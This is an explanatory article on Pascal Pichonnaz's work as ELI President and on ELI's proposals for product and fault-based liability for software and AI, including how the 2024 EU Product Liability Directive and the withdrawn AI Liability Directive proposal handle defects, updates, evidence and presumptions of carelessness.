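# Pascal Pichonnaz and the European Law Institute on liability for artificial intelligence

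## Pichonnaz, the European Law Institute and the basic kinds of liability

Pascal Pichonnaz is a Swiss professor of private law and Roman law at the University of Fribourg. From September 2021 to September 2025 he was President of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body in Vienna that drafts model rules and advises on European law. During his presidency, the European Union was deciding who should pay when software or artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a new version of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the EU law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products. It also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims for harm from AI. The EU adopted the new PLD in 2024, but the Commission later withdrew the AI proposal. ELI had already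 written on both subjects, and Pichonnaz was one of the seven lawyers who signed its answer to the Commission's consultation, the 2022 Response.

### Career and offices

Pichonnaz came to AI from contract law and legal history. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his Fribourg chair to 1 October 2001, after a year there as associate professor. His doctoral thesis dealt with contracts that become impossible or excessively burdensome to perform, and his second thesis with set-off, the cancelling of mutual debts against each other. He teaches contract law, comparative law, European consumer law and Roman law, and regularly sits as an arbitrator. From January 2019 to December 2023 he was president of the Federal Consumer Commission, which advises the Swiss government on consumer matters, after seven years as its vice-president. Since November 2023 he has also belonged to a government advisory committee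 on making Swiss legislation fit for digital use.

AI is a recent and fairly small part of this work. Pichonnaz's *List of Publications* (2026) includes six essays and short pieces of his own on AI from between 2022 and April 2026, but far more on construction contracts and Roman law. His University of Fribourg staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Pascal Pichonnaz*, lists among his courses "AI Legal Framework" and one on the EU's AI Act and developments elsewhere.

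He joined ELI's Council, its main decision-making body, in September 2017 and became a vice-president in September 2019. The Council elected him President on 11 February 2021 by an overwhelming majority, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Council Elects Next ELI President, Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2021). He took over that September from Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, and the Council re-elected him in February 2023. Terms last two years and are renewable once, so he had to leave in 2025. His successor is Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a professor at Carlos III University in Madrid, who closed the handover meeting as the new President, according to the European Law Institute's *Minutes of the Council Meeting of 23 September 2025* (2025). All three presidents are among the seven authors who signed the 2022 Response.

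### How ELI makes a text

ELI is a private association under Belgian law, with its legal seat in Brussels and its secretariat in Vienna. Under the European Law Institute's *Articles of Association* (2022), which were in force for most of Pichonnaz's presidency, the voting members, or Fellows, elect a Council of up to 56 people. The Council elects an Executive Committee of seven, which runs the association day to day. A Senate of senior jurists gives advice.

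An ELI text on AI can begin as an innovation paper, a response to a public consultation or a full project. Innovation papers are the least demanding of the three. Members propose an idea for a text, which is usually no longer than ten pages and need not rest on comprehensive research. Under the European Law Institute's *ELI Innovation Paper Call 2022* (2022), the Executive Committee picked the most promising proposal and the author presented a draft to the Council. All members then had a month to comment before the Council endorsed or rejected the result.

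A full project takes longer. The current sequence comes from the European Law Institute's *ELI Project Guidelines* (2024):

1. The prospective authors submit a proposal and a feasibility study, with an outline of the rules and a sample of them. The Executive Committee sends a mature version to the Council with a recommendation, and the Council adopts it, asks for more work or declines.
2. The Council appoints reporters, who do the drafting, any other members of the project team, and a group of expert advisers. Two or three of the advisers come from the Council itself and act as assessors. They watch over quality and write a separate report at the end.
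3. A consultative committee, open to all individual members, comments on the drafts. Its members are often generalists from outside the field.
4. The reporters report progress at least twice a year. Towards the end they produce three successive drafts for the Council, and a meeting goes through the earliest of these provision by provision.
5. The Council approves the final draft, returns it or rejects it. The Fellows then have at least three weeks to vote, and can only accept or refuse the text as a whole.

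ELI's Council approved the institute's rules on enforcing claims against digital assets in March 2025, and its members approved them in May 2025, according to *ELI Principles and Guidance for Enforcement Against Digital Assets* (2025), an announcement by UIHJ, the international union of judicial officers.

When ELI has to react quickly, an accelerated procedure requires only the Council's approval, not a vote of the Fellows. This matters for AI because the Commission sets short deadlines. In the product liability work, one text led to another under that pressure. The Council approved an innovation paper by Christian Twigg-Flesner, a professor at Warwick, on 21 January 2021, as the European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2021/1* (2021) records. The Commission opened its consultation that autumn, and a small group under the Austrian tort lawyer Bernhard Koch had to answer by 10 January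 2022. Wendehorst had by then written a tentative draft of a new directive, but the group had no time to discuss it. The group developed her draft further in the spring, and the Council approved the result on 5 July 2022. The European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) describes itself as "very tentative in nature" and as a toolbox. Its advisers included people from the European consumer organisation, the insurers' federation, the bar associations and a body of personal injury lawyers, so both sides of a damages claim were represented before the Council voted.

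None of these texts has legal force of its own. ELI can propose a directive, but only the EU institutions can enact one, and courts do not have to follow ELI's interpretation of existing directives. At most, ELI can make a text an official statement of the association. ELI's influence depends on whether legislators, judges and practising lawyers find the drafting useful.

That status is also limited evidence of what any one person thinks. ELI publishes approved projects with itself as editor and the reporters as authors; other team members may become secondary authors if ELI and the reporters agree. The European Law Institute's *Revised ELI Project Guidelines* (2018), which applied when the group wrote the 2022 Response, required anyone presenting unfinished project work in public to make clear at the start that it was not yet ELI's position.

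### What a President decides

The President represents ELI, convenes and chairs the meetings of the members, the Council and the Executive Committee, and checks that the staff and officers carry out decisions. The President binds the association to a contract by signing it together with a vice-president. The President's vote breaks ties only in the Executive Committee. In the Council, the President has one vote like everybody else, and a tied proposal fails.

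The President therefore cannot adopt an ELI text alone. The President has more influence at earlier stages, because the Executive Committee looks for possible projects, chooses among innovation papers, sets the Council's agenda and can send a final draft back to its reporters. But under the statute, a member of the Executive Committee who is involved in a project may not take part in any ELI body's decisions on it. This rule applied to Pichonnaz in late 2022, when he belonged to the team that commented on the Commission's product liability proposal. The European Law Institute's *Articles of Association* (2025), in force since 2 April 2026, keep both the voting rules and this conflict-of-interest rule.

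The European Law Institute's *2025 Elections Brochure* (2025), issued for the Council elections with Pichonnaz's name as President, likewise gives Council members the tasks of choosing projects, appointing teams and approving results.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Instruments* lists thirteen instruments under "Law and Governance for the Digital Age", nine of which date from 2022 to 2025. Pichonnaz, as President, should not be credited with all nine, since other people drafted most of them and some of the work was under way before he took office. In his last report to the members, on 23 September 2025, he went through the project portfolio and urged members to help translate finished texts, according to the European Law Institute's *Minutes of the ELI Membership Meeting* (2025). After leaving office, he spoke at an event in July 2026, summarised in the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar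 on Product Liability and Digital Harms* (2026). He asked whether the 2024 directive balances consumer protection, innovation and legal certainty, and concentrated on its rules of evidence.

### Who signed which AI text

Pichonnaz signed these texts, as an author or as a member of the project team:

- January 2022: the 2022 Response, with six others.
- July 2022: the draft of a revised PLD. He was a team member; Koch and the French professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti were the reporters.
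- Late 2022: the European Law Institute's *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive*, again as a team member under the same two reporters.
- September 2025: a response on the EU's consumer agenda, partly about AI, with Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska.

ELI adopted these texts by other authors while he was President:

- 2022: model rules for assessing the impact of algorithmic systems that public authorities use.
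- May 2022: an innovation paper on automated decision-making, the use of software to take or prepare decisions that affect people.
- 2023: an interim report on whether EU consumer law is ready for automated decision-making.
- 2024: principles on co-generated data, which several parties help to produce.
- December 2024: a response on the definition of an AI system in the AI Act, which the Council approved and ELI sent to the Commission on 11 December, as the European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024) reports.
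- 2025: principles and model rules on digital assistants that conclude consumer contracts.

Work on two further texts began before his presidency:

- January 2021: Twigg-Flesner's innovation paper on product liability.
- 2021: principles for a data economy, a joint work with the American Law Institute.

The European Law Institute's supplement to the draft PLD, *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, followed in 2026 under his successor. It was the subject of the July 2026 event.

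The 2022 Response is the best evidence in this list for Pichonnaz's views on AI liability. It opens with "The authors welcome the opportunity", and its seven authors also published it under their own names in a law journal. However, it does not show which of them wrote which passage.

### Four kinds of liability

Much of the debate over AI liability concerns what a victim should have to prove. Suppose a dog gets through its owner's garden gate and bites a visitor's hand, and she has to pay a doctor. Under all the rules below, she must prove that she was hurt and that this dog did it. What else she must prove depends on the rule.

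Fault liability requires the victim to prove that the defendant behaved wrongly. The visitor has to show, for example, that the owner knew the latch was broken and let the dog run loose anyway. If nobody can establish how the gate came to be open, she gets nothing. She may also struggle to prove that the owner was at fault in raising the dog. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) point out in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability* that an animal's bad behaviour can result from many earlier acts of its keeper, such as how they trained it, which nobody can reduce to a single mistake.

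Strict liability does not depend on wrongful behaviour. Once the visitor has proved the bite and her injury, the owner pays, even if the latch was good and the training careful. Legislators usually reserve this rule for things or activities that create a special risk, and make the keeper liable, meaning the person who benefits from the thing and controls it. In some EU countries, for example, the keeper of a car is liable because the car was involved in the accident, whether a person or a computer was driving. French law comes close to this for animals. According to Koch and colleagues, the keeper escapes liability only by proving a significant fault of the victim or an act of a third party that set off the harm.

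Under a rule of presumed breach of duty, the law assumes that the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise. The visitor again proves only the bite and the injury, and the owner then has to prove that he took proper care. Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations works this way: the keeper avoids liability by proving that he took all the care the circumstances required, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. If nobody knows how the gate came open, the visitor wins, although she would lose on the same facts under fault liability. Koch and colleagues add that the more dangerous the animal is, the harder it should be for the keeper to prove proper care.

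They group German law with the Swiss rule, but this is not quite right for pets. Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, the keeper can plead proper care only for a domestic animal that serves his occupation or livelihood, such as a farmer's guard dog. Liability for a pet is strict. Swiss lawyers call liability under Article 56 "simple objective liability", and Pichonnaz used the French form of that phrase in the title of a 2022 essay on AI. A reader who translates it as "strict liability" will think he proposed something much harsher than he did.

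Vicarious liability makes one person liable for harm done by a helper, such as an employee. Suppose the dog's owner employs a dog-walker, who carelessly lets the dog off its lead beside the gate. The visitor must prove that the walker did the job badly, but not that the owner made a mistake. The conditions vary by country. In Switzerland and Germany, for example, an employer can avoid liability by proving that he chose and supervised the employee with care. The rule also assumes that there is a person whose conduct a court can measure against a standard, so it needs some adjustment to apply to software.

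Product liability under the PLD is strict, so the victim need not show that the producer was careless. But she has to prove more than she would under the strict rule for dogs. She must show that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, and that this defect caused her harm.

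## How ELI proposed to extend product liability to software and AI

### A claim under the 1985 directive

Under the 1985 directive, an injured person had to prove a defect but did not have to explain it. If the handle of a new kettle came off and she scalded her foot, she could prove the defect just by showing that a kettle should not do this. It was up to the producer to find out which rivet had failed and why. She could sue the maker of the kettle or of a faulty part, a company that sold the kettle under its own brand, or the firm that imported it into the EU. Each liable firm owed her the full amount, and the firms settled their shares among themselves under national law.

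The claimant could recover only for death, personal injury, and damage above a threshold of 500 euros to other property that she used privately. The producer could avoid liability by proving a defence, for example that the defect probably arose after it had put the product "into circulation". Another was the development risk defence, which applied if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The claimant's rights ended ten years after the product went into circulation.

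Software fitted this scheme badly. The directive covered movable things and electricity. Lawyers generally accepted that software installed in a device was part of the device, but they disagreed about whether the directive covered apps that users download separately. A producer who sends out updates for years does not put the product into circulation at a single moment. The directive did not include lost files among the recoverable losses. When connected devices from several firms fail together, the victim may be unable to tell which device was defective.

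### ELI's four texts

*Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, Twigg-Flesner's innovation paper for the European Law Institute, kept the basic design of the 1985 directive and adapted its terms to digital products. A year later, Koch and colleagues endorsed his principles in the second part of the 2022 Response and added reforms unrelated to software. They also rejected a separate regime for medicines. They argued that separate rules for one group of products would lead to demands for separate rules for others, starting with AI, and would abandon the idea of one set of rules for all products.

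The draft directive of July 2022 turned these ideas into 22 articles with comments. The same team, without Twigg-Flesner, then reviewed the Commission's own proposal article by article in the European Law Institute's *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023, "the Feedback"). They called the proposal a solid foundation and asked for many changes. The EU adopted the final text, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, on 23 October 2024. According to the preamble in the official German version, the European Union's *Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* (2024), the EU replaced the 1985 directive instead of amending it because the changes to it were so extensive.

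### Software, online services and AI as products

Koch and colleagues proposed to treat software as a product whether it comes inside a device, as a download or as an online service. They saw no reason to distinguish a developer who sells a program and updates it from one who rents out access to the same program. AI was covered because it is software. The project team that wrote the European Law Institute's draft directive discussed naming AI separately but decided that this would add nothing of substance.

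Koch and colleagues treated raw data differently. If a navigation device misleads a driver because another company delivered bad map data, they would not make the device's producer liable for the map. They thought contract law could usually deal with such data. The Court of Justice of the EU had made a similar distinction in 2021 in *Krone*, when it refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper.

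The 2024 directive matches most of this. Software is a product under the directive however it reaches the user, but information as such is not. The EU did not define "software", although ELI had recommended the terms "digital content" and "digital service" from existing consumer law. It also exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The directive is stricter than the 2022 Response on data. A continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system is a "related service", so the system's producer can be liable for bad data if it controls the supply.

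The missing definition matters most for chatbots and social media, because a genuine service falls outside the directive while software that people use online falls inside it. In June 2026 Pichonnaz and the six others who wrote the 2022 Response suggested, in the European Law Institute's supplement, asking who is mainly using the software. They compared a car owner with a taxi passenger. The owner chooses the car, decides when to start it, steers it and checks that she has arrived, whereas the taxi firm does all this for its passenger. By the same reasoning, someone who types prompts into a companion chatbot is using the software herself, so the chatbot is a product and its provider may be liable if a defect leads it to encourage suicide. When a hospital uses an AI tool to look for cancer, the patient receives a service from the hospital, but the tool is still a product for which its developer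 can be liable. Pichonnaz and his co-authors call their test tentative, since only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

### Updates and the meaning of a defect

Koch and colleagues would let a producer use the defence that a defect arose later only if it also proved that the defect was absent from its most recent update. The victim would not have to find out whether the defect came from the original program or an update. Under ELI's draft directive, the producer would also be liable for harm caused by the lack of an update that safety law required. Anyone else who released an update without the producer's consent would be liable for it as a separate product.

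The 2024 directive also extends liability beyond the moment of sale, but bases it on the producer's control. While a producer controls a product, it is liable for defects in its updates and for failing to supply updates "necessary to maintain safety". The same idea applies to AI that changes with use. If a system learns dangerous behaviour because its producer designed it to learn, the producer cannot argue in its defence that the system was safe when sold.

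ELI's draft and the 2024 directive both keep the basic test of a defect from 1985, and both also treat a product as defective if it breaches a legal safety requirement. ELI also wanted to treat any product that is less safe than its own design as defective, which would have made manufacturing errors easier to prove, but the EU did not add this. For AI, the general test leaves much to judges. The seven authors observed in 2026 that mistakes are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, so one harmful error does not prove a defect. A national court will have to decide, for example, how often the public must expect a skin-cancer app to be wrong.

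### A smart watch with another company's app

Several of these rules apply in an example that Koch and colleagues took from the EU's Sale of Goods Directive. A smart watch works only with an app that another company supplies and the owner downloads onto her phone. Suppose an error in the app makes the watch overheat and burn her wrist.

Under the 2022 Response, she sues the watchmaker. She must prove that she was burned, that the watch with its app was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the burn. She does not have to prove that the error was in the app rather than the watch. The watchmaker compensates her and then claims the money back from the developer, usually under a contract between them, so the developer normally pays in the end. She could also sue the developer directly, which would help if the watchmaker were bankrupt, but under ELI's draft she would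 then also have to prove that the flaw in the app made the watch defective.

The 2024 directive leads to the same result if the app was under the watchmaker's control, meaning that the watchmaker supplied it or consented to the other company supplying it. Making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand of app is not enough. Without such control, the wearer has to sue the developer, whose app is a product in its own right. Under ELI's draft, by contrast, software is part of a device if the device needs it to do what the producer says it does. A phone's operating system would be part of the phone, but a banking app that the owner installs would not.

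The watchmaker may have to bear the loss itself. Article 12 of the 2024 directive bars it from recovering the loss from a micro or small software company if it waived that right in their contract.

Under ELI's draft, the owner of the ruined watch could claim its value from the developer, though not from the watchmaker. The Commission proposed to exclude damage that a component does to the product containing it. ELI objected with an example about tyres. Under the proposal, the owner of a car wrecked by defective tyres could claim for the car from the tyre maker if she had bought the tyres separately, but not if they came with the car. The EU kept the exclusion, so the owner of the watch has to rely on sales law.

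### Refurbishers and marketplaces

Koch and colleagues wanted companies that refurbish and resell used products to be liable like producers. Someone who buys a refurbished phone relies on the refurbisher to have checked that it is safe, whereas someone who gets their own phone back from a repairer can compare it with its earlier state and complain under the contract. In January 2022 the group argued that a refurbisher should not escape liability by showing that the defect was there before the refurbishment. The Feedback suggested a considerably milder rule, with a defence for defects in parts that the refurbishment did not affect.

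The 2024 directive makes a person liable as a producer if they substantially modify a product outside the original producer's control and then put it on the market. According to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*, this includes outside developers who make unauthorised substantial changes to software. The rule may not cover refurbishers. The Feedback team had warned that refurbishing a car only reverses its wear, unlike tuning, which modifies it.

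ELI's draft would make an online marketplace liable for goods from outside the EU if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU and a consumer would think the product came from the marketplace or a trader under its control. The Commission adopted a similar condition about what the consumer would think, but let the marketplace avoid liability by naming the supplier within a month. The Feedback team replied that such a marketplace acts as an importer and should be liable as one, ahead of companies that only store and dispatch the goods. The EU kept the Commission's approach.

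### Lost data

The European Law Institute's draft lists damage to files as a separate kind of harm. Compensation would depend on the actual loss, so a person with a backup might receive only the cost of retrieving it. The draft also covers leaks of personal or other data and drops the old exclusion of business property.

The 2024 directive is narrower. It protects only natural persons, and it covers data that a defect destroys or corrupts, but not data that a defect exposes. It excludes data used for any professional purpose, but excludes other property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. If a defective lamp sets fire to a laptop that a freelance designer uses both for work and at home, she can claim for the laptop, but not for the files she used for both purposes. The directive also excludes pure economic loss and many typical harms from AI, such as discrimination.

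### Proof, linked products and withheld logs

In its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies proposed the idea of a "commercial and technological unit" for linked products. Whether several products form such a unit depends on how far firms market them together, how much they rely on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. Twigg-Flesner took up this idea, and Koch and colleagues drafted a sentence on it for the directive. If a smoke alarm, its hub and its app formed a unit and no alarm sounded during a fire, the victim would only have to prove that the unit as a whole was defective and caused her damage, and every firm that supplied a part could be liable for the full loss. Koch and colleagues limited this to firms that had contracts with each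 other.

ELI's own draft contains no article on such units, although its summary lists them among the ideas it adopts. Under the draft, a court would instead consider how a product foreseeably interacts with others, and how likely it is that the harm came from the product or from another cause attributable to the defendant. The 2024 directive also makes foreseeable interaction relevant to whether a product is defective, but it has no rule for the unit as a whole. Of ELI's ideas that did not become law, treating these products as a unit is probably the most useful for people harmed by connected devices.

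The producer often holds the best evidence, such as a log of what an AI system did. Koch and colleagues were wary of simply reversing the burden of proof, because the producer can find it just as hard to disprove a point as the victim would to prove it, so a reversal often decides the case. They preferred to make the defendant hand over its logs. If it refused, the court could presume that the logs would have supported the victim, as the expert group had also suggested. ELI's draft goes further where the law requires a product to keep records. The defendant then has to disprove the defect or the causal link if the product has no means of recording, or if the company that controls the records withholds them.

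Under the 2024 directive, once a claimant has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose any relevant evidence, not only logs. If the defendant disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant still has to establish causation. The Feedback suggested allowing access before a lawsuit as well, because a victim may need the evidence to decide whether to sue, and whom. The directive allows this access only once proceedings have begun.

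Another presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulties because a case is technically complex. The Commission wanted them to show that a defect or causal link was likely "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence". The European Law Institute found this confusing because a 51% probability should satisfy a likelihood test, but courts in most countries would read the quoted words as requiring more. The final Article 10 omits those words.

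### Defences and the ten-year limit

ELI doubted the development risk defence in all four texts. In 1997 an adviser to the Court of Justice argued that a producer could not be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. The Feedback team answered that such a paper would now be online and that software would translate it, so the law should specify what a producer must show. They accepted that abolishing the defence might be politically impossible, but wanted countries that had already excluded it, wholly or for some products, to remain free to do so. Article 18 of the 2024 directive allows this.

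The ten-year limit drew sharper criticism. Some medicines cause illness decades after a patient takes them. In *Howald Moor v Switzerland* (2014), a case about asbestos, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to a fair trial because the time limit on the victim's claim had run out before he could know he was ill. The European Law Institute's draft therefore has no ten-year limit for death or injury. For other harm, the ten years would restart with each authorised update. If machine learning had caused the defect, the producer could rely on the limit only by proving that the defect did not stem from the product as supplied or from an update.

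The Commission proposed 15 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, and the Feedback team doubted that this was enough. Article 17 of the 2024 directive allows 25 years for such injuries and keeps ten for everything else.

### Objections from industry and insurers

While negotiators were finishing the directive, the technology-industry website Project DISCO published *Product Liability Directive*, which accused the EU institutions of praising innovation while making rules that discourage it, and called for "four key fixes". It described product liability as a last resort for people whose contract and fault claims have failed. This is legally wrong, because a victim can rely on product liability first, but it is closer to how the 1985 directive was used in practice. Koch and colleagues report that in its first decades people in most member states made little use of that directive,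 since they had other claims.

In 2022 Marco Visser, apparently the same man who had advised ELI's team for Insurance Europe, wrote in the liability journal *PHi* about product liability insurance and the draft's list of compensable harm. In the same issue (Klindt, Visser and colleagues, 2022), two other contributors called the Commission's proposals on product liability and AI a "Doppelwumms", roughly a double bang, of stricter liability.

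ELI's reply rests on Twigg-Flesner's second principle. Too much protection for victims could discourage companies from developing digital technology, but too little could make consumers distrust it and stop buying. On business property, ELI's project team answered that producers can buy insurance. They also noted that only Germany and Spain had capped a producer's total liability for identical defects, and that insurers elsewhere seemed to cope without a cap. But the draft does not estimate what the wider liability would cost. Koch and colleagues were themselves unsure about the argument about consumer trust, because it may seem odd to make compensation easier for a technology that people associate with lower risk.

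According to the European Law Institute's summary of his July 2026 talk on this balance, Pichonnaz saw open questions about proving psychological harm and addictive design, and about damage with several possible causes.

### How much influence ELI had

In the 2026 supplement, the seven authors write that ELI's work "visibly inspired and informed" both the Commission's proposal and the final directive, and that EU institutions had informally received much of it during drafting. This is ELI's own account, and the overlap between its work and the directive does not alone prove it, because ELI and the Commission could both have drawn on the 2019 expert report and the same earlier EU laws.

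Changes that the EU made after the Feedback are somewhat better evidence of ELI's influence. The team had asked the EU to move the rules on damage out of the definitions, expressly mention non-economic loss such as pain, and state that online software services are products. It also wanted a person who modifies a product to be liable only if that person then puts it on the market. The final directive does all of this. But other groups may have asked for the same changes, and the EU rejected ELI's proposals on data leaks, marketplaces and a separate liability for breaches of safety law. A statement from the Commission, Parliament or Council crediting ELI would be much stronger evidence, but the supplement cites none.

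### When the new rules apply

The 2024 directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Member states must change their national laws by 9 December 2026, and they generally may not offer victims more or less protection than the directive does, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

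Many member states were late in transposing the directive. In an April 2026 survey by the law firm Wolf Theiss, cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026), most had not yet done so and several had not even published a draft. Germany planned to replace its 1989 Product Liability Act with a new one that expressly covers software and AI, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Delay matters to victims because they cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until their country transposes it, they depend on how far national courts can interpret the old law in line with the directive.

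Switzerland is outside the EU, so it does not have to transpose the EU's new product liability rules. Its Product Liability Act is modelled on the 1985 directive, and Swiss lawyers still disagree about whether it covers software. The more common view is that it does, even for downloads, but Legalease's *Product Liability* (2025) reports that lawyers were still waiting for a court to clarify this. A Swiss company that sells software in the EU will face the new rules there, but a customer in Switzerland who suffers the same harm may first have to argue that the program is a product.

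## Liability when no product defect can be shown

Even under the 2024 directive, some people harmed by AI have no product liability claim. They may be unable to prove a defect, their loss may be purely financial, or they may want to sue a business that used the AI but did not make it. In Part III of the 2022 Response, Koch and colleagues look for a rule to cover these cases. They start from the position that victims should not go uncompensated merely because a new technology caused the harm.

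### Why fault is hard to prove

Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a smart garden watering system that floods the premises. The system itself may be unsafe, but the cause could also be a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or bad weather data from another company.

Koch and colleagues name five features of AI that make such a case hard to win under fault liability. The first is complexity. Many firms and devices contribute, sometimes without the firms knowing of each other, and the harm may come from how they interact. The second is openness, because the system keeps changing after the sale. One firm may release a security update before another does, or the owner may have to install it. The system is also vulnerable, since it depends on data that may be wrong and on connections that an attacker can exploit. Because it is autonomous, it may react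 to a new situation in a way that nobody programmed, which leaves the court without an obvious human decision to judge. Finally, the system is opaque, so even someone who can see the program and its data may be unable to explain why it opened the valve.

Koch and colleagues think fault liability can still help some victims. For example, if the law spells out in advance what a careful operator must do, the victim can compare the defendant's conduct with those duties. But for some uses of AI, they expect a fault rule to leave victims with too little compensation or none.

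### A presumption of carelessness

Strict liability would remove much of this difficulty, because the victim would only have to show that the AI was involved in the harm. Koch and colleagues reject it as a general rule because legislators reserve it for special dangers, and how dangerous AI is depends on where and how people use it. They would consider it for particular systems whose mere use is dangerous, but they do not think the "high-risk" label in the AI Act is enough to justify it. That label also covers software for sorting job applications, which can treat people unfairly but is unlikely to injure them.

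For many other uses they suggest a rebuttable presumption that the defendant breached an objective duty of care. The defendant would then have to prove that it took proper care over matters such as programming, design, monitoring and safeguards for connections to other systems. Koch and colleagues give three reasons:

- The victim often cannot look inside the system and identify a particular mistake.
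- Designers and producers can do most to avoid the harm, and the presumption encourages them to build in safeguards and ways of explaining what went wrong.
- The rule adapts to new technology, because the defendant must prove that it did everything one could reasonably expect given the knowledge of the time.

The second reason is weaker when the defendant only uses the AI. A clinic that licenses a diagnostic program can train its staff and check the results, but it cannot redesign the program. The third reason is in tension with ELI's work on product liability, in which ELI repeatedly doubted a defence that relies on the state of scientific knowledge. The two positions are compatible only because the presumption still bases liability on carelessness, whereas product liability is strict.

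Koch and colleagues would also use the presumption cautiously. Following the 2019 expert report, they would apply it where, for instance, establishing the standard of care and proving its breach would involve "disproportionate difficulties and costs". They also ask why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. They write that there may be good reasons, but that a legislator who creates special rules has to give them.

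A separate rule covers AI that does the work of a human helper. If a clinic would be liable for a receptionist who books a patient for the wrong treatment, it should be liable to the same extent for software that makes this mistake. The court would compare the software with a human doing the same job until such software prevents harm better than people do, and after that with similar technology on the market. The rule would not harmonise vicarious liability itself, so a Swiss employer could presumably still plead careful selection and supervision. A court would then have to decide what careful selection and supervision mean for a program.

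Koch and colleagues see no need to make AI a legal person for liability purposes, a possibility the European Parliament had raised for advanced robots in 2017. In *IA*, Cursi (2026), a professor of Roman law in Rome, explains why it would achieve little. Somebody would still have to provide the money for the machine to pay victims. Victims might then be limited to that money, while the people who would otherwise be liable escape liability. Legislators can create a compensation fund without making the machine a person.

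### How far AI resembles an animal

Koch and colleagues support their presumption by comparing AI with animals. In both cases the victim can rarely trace the harm to one mistake in training, and even a trained dog may do something unexpected. The keeper knows this and should take precautions, so many European legal systems presume that the keeper was careless.

The comparison with animals explains well why a victim should not have to reconstruct the whole history of a system. It is less useful for choosing the liability rule, because the three laws that Koch and colleagues cite differ on whether keepers can avoid liability by proving they took proper care. Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations allows every keeper this defence, section 833 of the German Civil Code allows it only to keepers of working animals, and French law does not allow it at all. A French lawyer could therefore use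 the same comparison to argue for something close to strict liability.

It also works poorly where one company makes the AI and another uses it. A dog's owner controls it day to day and has often trained it. With AI, the developer usually trains the system and a customer decides where to use it, though both may influence it through updates and settings. A presumption could therefore make the customer liable for training it never saw, or the developer liable for a use it never intended.

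Courts also have long experience of judging what a careful dog owner does but much less of judging care with AI, so a defendant in an AI case may not know what it has to prove. One judge might find a developer's test reports sufficient, while another might treat the accident itself as evidence that the tests were inadequate. A single flaw in a program can also harm many people at once, because thousands of customers may run the same version.

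### Pichonnaz's own essays

Pichonnaz defended a similar solution under his own name in 2022, in an essay for a volume honouring his colleague Franz Werro. His publication list gives the essay's main title as *La responsabilité pour l'intelligence artificielle* ("Liability for artificial intelligence"). In the subtitle, he recommends simple objective liability (*responsabilité objective simple*) as a nuanced solution.

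Simple objective liability is a Swiss category between fault liability and liability for special dangers, such as a car keeper's liability. It makes people liable for failing to meet an objective standard of care, or for the bad condition of something they own, even if they are not personally to blame. Animal keepers and employers can avoid liability by proving proper care, but under Article 58 of the Code of Obligations the owner of a defective building cannot. The 2022 Response refers to Article 56, which covers animal keepers, and this suggests that Pichonnaz had in mind the kind of liability that can be avoided by proving proper care.

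The Response's passage on animals cites a Swiss rule from the category that Pichonnaz recommended in the same year, so he may have written it. This is only an inference, because six other private lawyers signed the text and the passage also relies on French and German law.

His second essay, on AI and lack of diligence (*défaut de diligence*) in establishing liability, opens a 2026 volume from a conference on liability law held at Fribourg in 2024. In 2022 he recommended a regime for legislators to adopt, while the later essay's title concerns the role of carelessness in liability claims. His emphasis may have changed because neither the EU nor Switzerland had adopted a special regime, so courts still had to apply existing duties of care. He may still support the 2022 solution.

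### The AI Liability Directive proposal

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) reports 233 responses to the consultation that ELI had answered. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, as well as an easier burden of proof. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate and warned against fully shifting the burden of proof. The Commission decided to start with more limited help for victims, in the form of rules on evidence. It would consider strict liability and insurance in a review five years after the deadline for member states to transpose the directive.

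The proposal covered non-contractual, fault-based claims. Individuals and companies could bring them for any kind of loss that national law recognised. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* contains the proposal's two main rules.

Under Article 3, a court could order a provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it if the claimant presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. A victim could apply before suing if the company had already refused a request for the evidence. ELI wanted the same early access in product liability cases, but the 2024 directive does not provide it. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption.

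Article 4 would have had the court presume a causal link between the defendant's breach of a legal duty and the AI's behaviour. For this, the claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, unless the court had already presumed this under Article 3. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI did, and the claimant had to prove that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the claimant would find the link between the breach and the AI's behaviour excessively difficult to prove.

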